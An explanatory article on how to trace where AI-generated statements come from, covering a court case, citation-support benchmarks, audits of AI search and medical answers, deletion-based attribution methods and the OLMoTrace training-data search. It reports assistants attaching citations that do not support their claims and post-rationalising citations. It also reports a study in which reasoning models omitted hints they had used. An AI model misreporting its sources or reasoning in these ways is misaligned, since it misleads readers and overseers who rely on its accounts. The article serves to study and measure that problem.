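2. **What does a missing trace mean?** The model may have invented the statement, inferred it or learned it in training, or the tool may have failed to find a source. Courts can get around this uncertainty by deciding who has to prove what. In Munich, Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and could not. But the publisher had to disprove a milder claim, that it worked with a certain debt collector, and also failed, so the court let that claim stand. A reader with no such rule has to know how often the tool misses sources that exist.

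3. **Can outsiders trace at all?** The publisher could compare the summary with its sources because Google displayed the links. If the false connection had come from training data, only Google could have looked for it, and the company under suspicion would have supplied the evidence about itself.

4. **Does anyone act on the result?** If readers do not open the sources and no forum asks questions, even a perfect trace changes nothing. If traces make readers less careful, it could do harm.

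## Does the cited document support the sentence?

The comparison that counted against Google in Munich tested whether the pages its summary linked to supported what the summary said. Anyone who can open the cited pages can run this test without access to the model or its training data, but checking is slow, and careful people still disagree about what a source implies. Researchers have tried to automate the test, and their tools are much better at finding the right document than the right sentence.

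### Sentence, source and date

Rashkin and colleagues call a sentence that passes their "according to" test "attributable to identified sources". The words "identified sources" add the condition that the system must supply the sources along with the sentence. The sentence about the 30-day convention therefore fails without a citation but passes with a suitable one. The verdict can also change over time. A page that gives George Harrison's date of death, in November 2001, supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" today but would not have in 2010.

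Their human judges first decided whether they could understand the sentence in its context, and only then whether the source supported it. After training, the judges reached moderate to high agreement on answers in conversation, summaries and descriptions of tables. Some disagreement is built into the definition, which relies on a "generic hearer" who affirms the sentence "with a chosen level of confidence", because a nurse and an accountant may well choose different levels.

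The test produces a single result for everything the system cites. If the system cites all 60 pages of the clinic's annual report for the 15% figure, the citation passes, but the reader still has to find two sentences there and work out that the model divided one number by another.

### Linking each sentence to its sources

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, set a task that would save the reader this work. For every sentence in a text, a tool must identify the source sentences it came from and label each link. The label is "quotation" if the sentence copies all or part of the source sentence, "compression" if it paraphrases or summarises it, "inference" if it draws a conclusion from it, and "other" in all remaining cases, including when it negates or contradicts the source. One sentence can have several links with different labels.

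To make an answer key, Zhu and colleagues took texts from existing English and Chinese datasets, mostly summaries and answers based on news stories, government reports and meetings. For each target sentence, three search methods each picked the ten best-matching source sentences, and the researchers kept those that at least two methods had picked. OpenAI's model GPT-4o then chose the sources from this shortlist and labelled them. Eight graduate students checked GPT-4o's choices and searched the documents for anything it had missed. This took them about 510 hours for 5,199 sentences. In one example, about a public library with over 12,000 books, GPT-4o had missed the source sentence that gave the size of the collection.

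Several students annotated the same tenth of the examples so that the researchers could measure their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement about which sentences were sources ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the language and the number of documents, but agreement about the labels was only 0.49 to 0.62. Even after weeks on the task, the students often disagreed about whether a sentence summarised its source or went beyond it, which limits how reliably their labels can be used to evaluate a tool.

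### Scoring a trace

Suppose the key lists two source sentences, A and B, and a tool reports A, B and C. Recall, the share of the right sources that the tool reports, is 2/2, or 100%. Precision, the share of reported sources that are right, is 2/3, or 67%. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 80%. Suppose that A is a compression and B an inference in the key, but the tool labels both as compressions. If a link counts only when its label is also right, the tool has one correct link out of the three it reported and the two in the key. That one wrong label lowers precision to 33% and recall to 50%, which halves F1 to 40%.

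Zhu and colleagues tested 11 models and averaged each model's score for finding sources with its score for both finding and labelling them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall F1, at 51. It scored about 64 for finding sources, but only about 39 when the labels also had to be right.

It reached 51 only when a search step first gave it a shortlist of candidate sentences, and scored less than 10 when it had to work from the full documents. The researchers had used the same kind of search step to start the answer key, which may have raised the models' scores a little. The search step also limited the models, because its shortlists contained only about 77% of the sources in the key.

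Inference was the hardest of the three main labels. In its shortlist test, GPT-4o correctly labelled 299 of the 672 links that were inferences according to the key, and called another 311 compressions. It also overused the label, as only 31% of the 979 links it called inferences were inferences in the key.

Calling an inference a compression is the worse of these mistakes for accountability, because readers will think the source made the claim when the model drew a conclusion, and somebody needs to check its reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may well do better at this, but inference was still the weak point in a study with more recent models.

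### Writing the answer and the trace together

TROVE's tools start from a finished text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to write the trace while generating the text. After each sentence, the model adds a tag with a document number, a sentence number within that document, and the label quotation, compression or inference. They dropped the label "other" because it was rare and had no clear meaning to train on.

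ReFInE, a dataset built for training and testing, consists of questions, source documents and long reference answers with a tag on each sentence. GPT-4o proposed the tags and annotators threw out badly formed ones. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported each statement and that the labels were right. The average answer has about four tags and between seven and eight links.

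Wei and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and first trained it to imitate the reference answers, tags included. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a formula scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The formula is:

R = α·R_sim + β·R_prov

R_sim rewards the content of the answer. For each sentence the model writes, the program finds the reference sentence closest in meaning and measures how much wording the two share. A sentence with no close counterpart scores zero, so padding an answer lowers its average score.

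R_prov rewards the trace and works in the opposite direction. For each sentence in the reference answer, the program finds the closest sentence the model wrote and calculates the F1 of its links, including their labels. If the model left the point out, the score for that reference sentence is zero. The weights α and β set how much each part counts.

This formula measures only agreement with a reference answer whose support the experts have checked, not whether a cited sentence supports the statement. This is a sensible shortcut because the experts can't read every answer that a model produces in training, but a good source gets no credit if it isn't in the reference.

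The trained model reached a provenance F1 of 51.2. Of the 14 other models, GLM-4.5 scored highest at 44.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 and GPT-5 only 17.9. Most of the improvement came from imitation. Qwen3-8B scored 32.5 before this training, 50.5 after imitating the reference answers and 51.2 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also noticeably improved another model's ratings of the answers and traces together.

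When Wei and colleagues left out R_sim, provenance F1 rose to 60.3, but the answers got worse: their overlap with the reference wording fell from 42 to 25 on one standard measure. A provider that wants the best traces may therefore have to accept worse answers, at least with this method.

The model's F1 was 92.4 when its traces were scored by document alone, ignoring sentence numbers and labels. Knowing which document was cited is nearly all a reader needs if it is a short news story, but may be of little use if it is a long contract.

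### What exact matching penalises

The difference between 51 and 92 comes partly from real errors and partly from the scoring. A link counts only if the document, the sentence and the label all match the key. The model gets no credit for citing the right sentence with the wrong label, the next sentence when it gives the same fact, or a second document that repeats that fact. Citing a source that supports the statement but isn't in the key lowers the model's precision.

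Three experts also rated the traces for 200 of the test questions by hand, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.83 for the model Wei and colleagues had trained, 3.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.17 for GPT-5 and 2.90 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5's F1 score was less than half of GLM-4.5's, yet the experts rated GPT-5's traces higher. GPT-5 probably cites reasonable sources in a way that differs from the key, which lowers its F1 score. Wei and colleagues' model also had an advantage on F1 because it had trained on answers from the same dataset, while the other models got only instructions and a single example.

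Human judges, however, also gave the models low scores on inference. The trained model averaged 1.94 out of 5, and none of the others scored above 1.26. The rating rules explain some of this, because a model got zero if it never used the inference label where the reference did. But missing labels are also a problem for a reader who needs to know which statements are the model's own conclusions.

How strict the scoring should be depends on how the trace will be used. An editor who will open the annual report anyway can tolerate a link to the wrong paragraph. A program that looks for every paper affected by a correction needs links that show which sentence depends on which figure.

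### Labelling the clinic's four sentences

"The clinic treated 40 patients in 2025" is a quotation with one link, and current tools should get it right. "15% were readmitted" is calculated from two figures, the 40 patients and the six readmissions, so it needs a link to each, with both links labelled as inferences.

A tool that finds both sentences but labels them as compressions scores 100% for finding sources and zero when the labels are also scored. The zero is deserved because the editor can't tell from the wrong label that there was a calculation. If the tool returns only "Six were readmitted", its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, and the reader can't see the total used to calculate the percentage.

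The sentence "Most readmissions were for infection" is harder to classify than it should be. The detailed instructions that Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o include a relation called "expansion", in which the target sentence "elaborates on or adds new details" to the source, and the final dataset counts expansions as inferences. By that definition, the sentence could pass as an inference from "Six were readmitted", because it adds a detail. But the same instructions ask for sources that cover every word of the target sentence, which should rule it out.

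Wei and colleagues more strictly require the conclusion to follow from the cited sentences with no more than reasonable common sense. Even so, "inference" is the label under which an invented cause can most easily pass for a sourced one, so an editor should check any sentence with that label. Neither dataset shows how often tools would make this mistake, because TROVE contains no invented text and the experts removed unsupported answers from ReFInE.

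The 30-day sentence has no source in the report. A poor tool might still link it to "Six were readmitted", because both are about readmission. Wei and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which the cited sentence is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim. An editor who only glances at the source could easily miss such an error.

Wei and colleagues warn that a model may cite its sources correctly while leaving out evidence on the other side. If the annual report also said that two of the six readmissions were planned, it would still support the 15% figure, but that figure alone would give the board the wrong impression of the clinic.

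### Audits of assistants in use

Benchmarks like these use fixed documents and an answer key. In ordinary use, an assistant relies on whatever its search finds, so the only way to learn how well the cited documents support its answers is to collect answers and check them.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, distinguishes between checking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Naser's test of scholarly references checked the first. Liu, Zhang and Liang checked the second in an early audit of AI search engines in 2023, and larger audits have followed.

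#### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers, partly on whether the sources supported the claims.

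They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. These figures don't measure support alone, because they also count answers that gave no sources, which was mainly a problem with Gemini. The 31% figure therefore depends heavily on Gemini.

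In many cases, though, the assistant gave a real link that didn't support the claim. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited contains no such description. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website but still concluded that, according to the website, he had not.

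Perplexity also tended to list far more sources than it referred to. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three of them. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references that look thorough but don't support the text "ceremonial citations".

The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want AI companies to use news differently. The journalists were often judging answers about their own employer's work, but they knew that work well and could recognise a false attribution that an outsider might miss. The products have changed since the summer of 2025, but the EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

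#### Medicine

Checking citations by hand takes a lot of work, so Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated most of it in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their system, SourceCheckup, collected answers from seven models to 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The prompts in an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), show that one model wrote a question from a page of medical information. The model being tested answered in two or three sentences with links, and another prompt told a model to split the answer into separate medical facts. A judge model then looked for each fact in the linked pages.

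Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and the sources sometimes contradicted them. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements had no support in the cited pages, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

In the earlier version, the judge model agreed with doctors 88% of the time. The disagreement makes a figure like 30% uncertain, but it is too small to explain a result of this size, and doctors who independently assessed the later results also confirmed them.

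#### Google's AI Overviews

The most recent of these audits tested the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, did the work at the request of the New York Times. According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company searched Google for difficult factual questions from a public test set and captured the summaries and their citations. One model compared the main answer with the known answer, and Oumi's own model checked every claim against the passages that Google had linked.

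Of 1,609 summaries written by Gemini 3, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were right and had support for every claim. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. The 39% and 67% figures are compatible because the average summary made three claims. If each claim had a 67% chance of support regardless of the others, only about 30% of three-claim summaries would be fully supported (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67).

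In 52% of the summaries, the answer was right but the linked passages did not support at least one claim. Some of these claims were probably extra details that nobody asked for. Still, a reader who needed to look up the answer could not have confirmed everything in the summary from the sources provided.

Oumi also compared two versions of Google's system on the same 158 questions. Between late 2025 and early 2026, when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, but a 14-point fall is probably more than chance. If the result holds more widely, people can't assume that citations will improve when answers do.

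Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong. The test set is deliberately difficult, so the first objection is fair, and citations for everyday questions may be better. The second matters less here, because errors in the official answers can't affect whether a linked passage supports a claim.

A more serious weakness is that Oumi judged support with its own product. Webb reports a manual check of that model in which it made few mistakes, but the check covered only 25 correct summaries. Oumi also had to assume that the model had seen only the linked passages. A claim with support elsewhere on the same page would have counted as unsupported, so the true rate of support is probably somewhat higher than 67%.

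The support test doesn't assess a source's quality. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Facebook was the second most common of the 5,380 sources Google cited, and Reddit was the fourth.

The results of the three audits can't be ranked against each other because the journalists looked for significant problems in an answer as a whole, while the two automated audits counted an answer as not fully supported if a single claim failed. All three found that working links often lead to pages that don't contain the claim. The auditors had no access to what went into the model's prompt, so the audits can't show where the unsupported claims came from.

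## Did the model use the document it cites?

A citation can pass every check for support and still misstate where the sentence came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose the search step fetches a page that contains the answer, which the model also learned in training. The model may take the answer from the page and cite it, or it may produce the answer from its weights and then cite the page because the answer appears there. The output is the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the document was in the prompt, supports the statement and helped to cause it.

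Post-rationalisation does little harm to a reader who only wants to confirm that Berlin is Germany's capital, because the cited page still supports the claim. Silvello lists verification, credit and provenance as three functions of citation in scholarship. A citation added after the answer can still serve for verification, but it doesn't help people who need to know what the answer depended on. If an engineer corrects a mistake in the cited page, the system may keep repeating it. A model that looks for a passage to match an answer it already has may also pass over passages that contradict it, and a reader who opens only the cited page won't notice.

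### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase from each answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so adding it should not change the citations of a model that cites documents for their content.

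The new answer repeated the original phrase 63% to 70% of the time. When it did, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. According to the paper's summary, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is easy to misread as an estimate of how many citations in ordinary use are unfaithful. The figure is the highest of the three rates above, which measure how often the model cited the passage after a phrase was planted in it.

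Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with planting and 100% of the time without it, so the high rate with planting is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

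In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Planting words this way moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. The control rate for relevant but uncited passages was zero.

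These rates are much lower than 57%, probably partly because the two tests had different rules. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the planted passage only in place of the original, whereas Command R+ could cite both. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, including those whose wording the model didn't repeat.

Khan and Bhuyan raise an objection to their own test. A model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the cartoon summary, because the summary now contains the words. They did not check by hand how often this explains the citation. Even so, a citation that changes when four stray words are added to a passage is poor evidence of where an answer came from.

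They also tested three versions of the same model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 points. Even so, the result is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on whether the model cited the passage it had used.

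### Changing the fact itself

Planted words test what attracts a citation. To test what the answer depends on, Abbas and colleagues changed facts in the passages. When they changed the release date of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, one model still wrote that the film came out in 1977 and cited three of the passages. When they changed the first iPhone's release date to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967. That answer is false, but the citation is faithful because the model used the altered year.

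Claims that came from memory usually carried citations too. The four models with 3 billion weights or more attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims taken from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

The measured share of claims from memory depends on how the researchers altered the passages. In an early version they forgot to change the titles, so a model could still read the true date there, which roughly doubled the measured rates. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the rate also rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. It is reasonable for a model to reject an impossible date, so the lower figure is probably closer to the rate for ordinary documents.

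Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more, from 1.2% at half a billion weights to 13.3% at 14 billion. The 14-billion-weight model also often reported the false date but added that the source seemed wrong. Commercial models are far larger, and the trend may not continue at their size.

### What happens inside one model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal computation from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation.

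When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for Uganda's capital, the citation depended heavily on the name "Uganda" appearing in both. The computation at "Uganda" in the question appeared to carry a signal that the name also occurred in the document, and copying that signal from one run to another was enough to restore or remove the citation. The computation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, though it should have been if the model cited the document because it found the answer there.

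van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow matching of names. This would explain the Batman cartoon rather well. However, they studied one model, mostly on one-sentence documents, and identified parts of the computation that matter without confirming the paths between them.

### Removing documents at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed the removal test into a general method:

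1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, giving each source an even chance of deletion, and compute the probability *p* that the model would write the original answer from what is left.
3. Convert *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier to fit with a linear formula.
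4. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit the formula below to the results.

Predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first source was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and likewise for the others. The weight w₁ is the first source's score, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure penalises non-zero weights, so most sources score exactly zero. The number of deletions needed therefore depends mainly on how many sources matter, and grows only slowly with the total number of sources. In one of the paper's examples, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect.

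A good score should predict what happens when someone deletes the source. By this standard, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat methods based on similarity of meaning, on the model's internal attention, and on deleting sources one at a time. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

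The method can also find a source that the model misread, which a search for support would miss. In the clinic example, "Six were readmitted" would probably score highly for the invented sentence about infection, even though it doesn't support that sentence. A high score without support is a useful sign that the model may have misread the source.

ContextCite may miss a source of the calculated 15% figure because it scores each sentence of the answer with the earlier sentences still in place. The model had already written that the clinic treated 40 patients, so it can still read that number in its own answer after the fact is deleted from the annual report. The report's sentence about 40 patients may therefore score close to zero, even though the calculation depends on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with a birth year followed by an age.

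### Two documents with the same fact

Suppose the search step fetches the annual report and a press release, and both say the clinic treated 40 patients. The model writes the original answer with probability 0.9 if its input includes at least one of these documents, and 0.1 if it includes neither.

| Annual report | Press release | Probability | Log-odds | Log-odds from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
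| kept | kept | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| kept | deleted | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| deleted | kept | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| deleted | deleted | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

An investigator who removes one document at a time sees no change, so each document scores zero. The linear fit gives a different result. With the annual report present, the average log-odds are 2.2. Without it, they are the average of 2.2 and −2.2, which is 0. The report's weight is the difference, 2.2, and by symmetry the press release has the same weight. (The penalty on non-zero weights would reduce both a little.)

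The fit is off by 1.1 in every row. It predicts that deleting one of the two documents would lower the probability from about 96% to 75%, but the probability would actually stay at 90%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of problem when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest holding out a few deletions to test the fit.

Both scores are calculated correctly. The first is zero because the model would have written the same thing if only this document had been missing. The weight of 2.2 reflects how much the document matters on average, across cases where the other document is present and cases where it is absent.

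The choice between the two scores matters if the clinic actually treated 60 patients and the hospital wants to know who misled it. Under the first score, the annual report's writer and the press office can each truthfully say that the answer would have been the same without their document. If the board accepts both defences, nobody is responsible for a mistake that the two documents caused together. The second score divides the effect between the documents, but it doesn't measure blame. If the press office copied the number from the annual report, the mistake came from the annual report alone, and no deletion test on the model can show this. The investigator should at least test the effect of deleting both documents together, and whoever corrects the figure has to correct it in both.

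Scores also depend on which other documents the search step fetched. If the annual report had been the only source, its weight would have been 4.4. If five documents had given the same figure, each would have had a weight of about 0.27. With ten such documents, a random deletion removes all of them only once in 1,024 tries, so 32 deletions would usually show no effect. If dozens of websites have copied a claim from one another, the claim could therefore appear to have no source.

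### Memory as another copy

The model's weights can hold another copy of a fact, which editing the prompt doesn't remove. Deleting the only document that states the fact may therefore have little effect. ContextCite then gives the document a low score, even if the model would have followed the document had it said something different.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether such methods could distinguish claims that came from the model's memory from claims that came from the passages. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model they tried it on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That model had only 35 claims from memory, so the estimate is rough. They attribute the result to deleting passages, which weakens the case for every possible answer, whereas changing the fact forces the model to choose between two answers.

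The best method tested compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, but it mostly detected whether the model already had the fact, rather than whether the model relied on memory. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested facts without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. If a system used this method to flag suspicious citations, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

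### Faster methods

Running a model 32 more times is practical for one disputed sentence but takes a lot of computation if done for every answer a service gives. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation by using attention weights, numbers that the model computes anyway and that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads. Averaging over all the heads works for some models and badly for others. The paper's method, AT2, uses deletion experiments to learn how far to rely on each head. This training takes about 64,000 runs but is done only once per model. After that, AT2 scores the sources for an answer in less than half the time of a single run, with accuracy close to that of many deletions.

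Another approach trains a model to imitate the results of deletion. In *SelfCite* (2025), a model trained on ContextCite's output had an average citation F1 of 65.7, compared with 64.3 for ContextCite itself with 32 deletions and 68.9 with 256. In *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues avoid both training and a fitted formula by removing a sentence and measuring how the model's predictions shift.

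Speed matters more when models work as agents over long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that ContextCite then needs 64 runs over the whole conversation for each statement, while attention-based methods need one. In one collection, the typical conversation had 77 sentences, more than the number of deletions, so without the penalty the results did not determine a unique set of weights.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that the others lack. Its method estimates the effect of deleting each token individually. The number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy required rather than the length of the prompt, and halving the permitted error roughly doubles it. The guarantee assumes that the model responds smoothly as tokens are faded out, and the experiments supporting this assumption used a model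 with only a billion weights.

None of these methods solves the problem of duplicates. Liaw and colleagues' method would quickly and accurately show that neither the annual report nor the press release made a difference. AT2 learns from the same kind of random deletions as ContextCite. Most of these methods also need probabilities or internal values that the providers of leading commercial models do not release, so an outsider can usually only edit a document and run the question again.

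### Asking the model what it used

Asking the model whether it used the document would be far easier. Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, so a model's explanation may be wrong. But many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text might be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models report the information they use. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Comparing answers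 with and without the hint is a removal test, and it detected uses of the hint that the models' written reasoning mostly omitted.

Both models are old now, and a model might well acknowledge a document it has been told to cite more readily than a hint that gives away the answer. Later evidence is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without written reasoning, though the study used only hints that encourage a model to agree with someone. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no planted hints and looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models again did better than others, but not perfectly.

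Users may also see only the final answer, which can omit things mentioned in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines these omissions in open models.

In law, a model often explains its verdict by naming a case or statute. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out that a model can invent a citation even when its verdict follows the real authority, or cite a real authority that its verdict does not depend on. Looking up the citation would reveal only the invented ones. To detect the other problem, the researchers altered the cited authority and checked whether the verdict changed.

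The hospital administrator can do much the same without access to the model's internals, by changing 40 to 50 in a copy of the annual report and asking the question again. They must first check that no other document in the prompt gives the old figure. If the answer is still 40, the figure came from somewhere else, even if the system cited the report.

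## Finding training text that resembles the output

If the administrator changes the figure in the annual report and the system still answers 40, the model may have learned the number in training. Retraining the model without the relevant document would test this, but it takes too much computation to do for every disputed sentence. Searching the training data for similar text takes seconds, but it measures only resemblance and can find too much or too little.

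### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of words

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released the best-known tool of this kind, OLMoTrace, in April 2025. This search is possible because Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool compares an answer with everything the model was trained on (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For the largest OLMo model at the time, that was 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

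Nobody could read through that much text for each answer, so Ai2 sorted it in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow it. If the training text were only "the clinic treated the patients", the list would be:

1. clinic treated the patients
2. patients
3. the clinic treated the patients
4. the patients
5. treated the patients

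Suppose the model writes "the patients recovered". The program finds where this would go in the list, between the fourth and fifth entries. In a sorted list, the entry that shares the longest opening with the new text must be next to it, so the program needs only one lookup to find the longest match, "the patients". Each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, so it takes only about 40 steps even with trillions of entries.

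OLMoTrace does this from every token in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Most of what remains is too ordinary to be interesting, so it keeps only the least probable matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It estimates the probability of a match by multiplying together how common each of its tokens is in the training data:

P(match) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

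A match gets a low probability if it is long or contains rare words. For each match it keeps, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It joins overlapping matches into a single highlight and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives higher scores to documents that share distinctive words with the question and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

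Joining matches can mislead a user. If one document contains "the clinic treated 40 patients" and another contains "40 patients in 2025", the tool may highlight "the clinic treated 40 patients in 2025" although no document contains that sentence. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) use their own version of the tool, which joins matches only when the combined text also occurs in a document. They had to write their own because Ai2 had released only an interface to the search engine, although Liu and colleagues call OLMoTrace "fully open-source". The two tools found the same longest matches, which is good evidence that OLMoTrace's basic search works.

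### What Ai2 says a match means

Liu and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score how relevant the documents were, on a scale from 0 to 3. The top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Of the top-ranked documents, 63.3% scored 2 or 3. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers had adjusted the tool's settings using the same 98 conversations.

Relevance here means being on the right topic. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a page about one of those symptoms scores 3 and a page about the symptoms of brain cancer scores 0. A page that contradicted the answer could still score 3, and the scale doesn't measure whether the page affected the model.

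The paper warns users not to interpret the matching documents as having caused the output, or as "supporting evidence or citations" for it. Yet one of its examples is fact-checking. OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user opens a matching page to see the context and who published it. This is consistent with the warning if the user only uses the match to find a relevant page quickly, then checks the claim themselves.

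Ai2's publicity was less careful. Its press release said that OLMoTrace provides "the data traces required for AI governance, auditing, and regulation", and GeekWire quoted its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that the tool turns "a black box to a glass box". In the same report, Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs Ai2's language research, was more cautious: "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, said that false documents in the training data had "ended up misleading the model", but a text match can't establish that those documents caused the output.

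Ai2 researchers also looked at 36 + 59, the sum Anthropic had used to study Claude's internal arithmetic, and found it with its answer several times in their own training data. GeekWire suggested that a model had possibly, or even probably, just repeated what it had seen. The finding doesn't show this, because the matches were in OLMo's data while Anthropic studied Claude, and a model that has learned to add will give the same answer as one that has memorised the sum. A better test would use sums that don't appear in the training data, which a model relying on memory alone would get wrong.

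Ai2 has since connected OLMoTrace to newer models. In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data", but the tool still looks for exact matches. Ai2's most recent releases, announced on 30 November 2026, begin with a set of small models for studying training, and the announcement doesn't mention a new version of OLMoTrace.

### Phrases that belong to nobody

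The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked the largest Olmo 3 model to write his conference biography. The model's reasoning included two false claims, that he had co-founded a company called co:here and that he had worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about another man. None of the documents it highlighted was about Willison, and it didn't show where either false claim came from.

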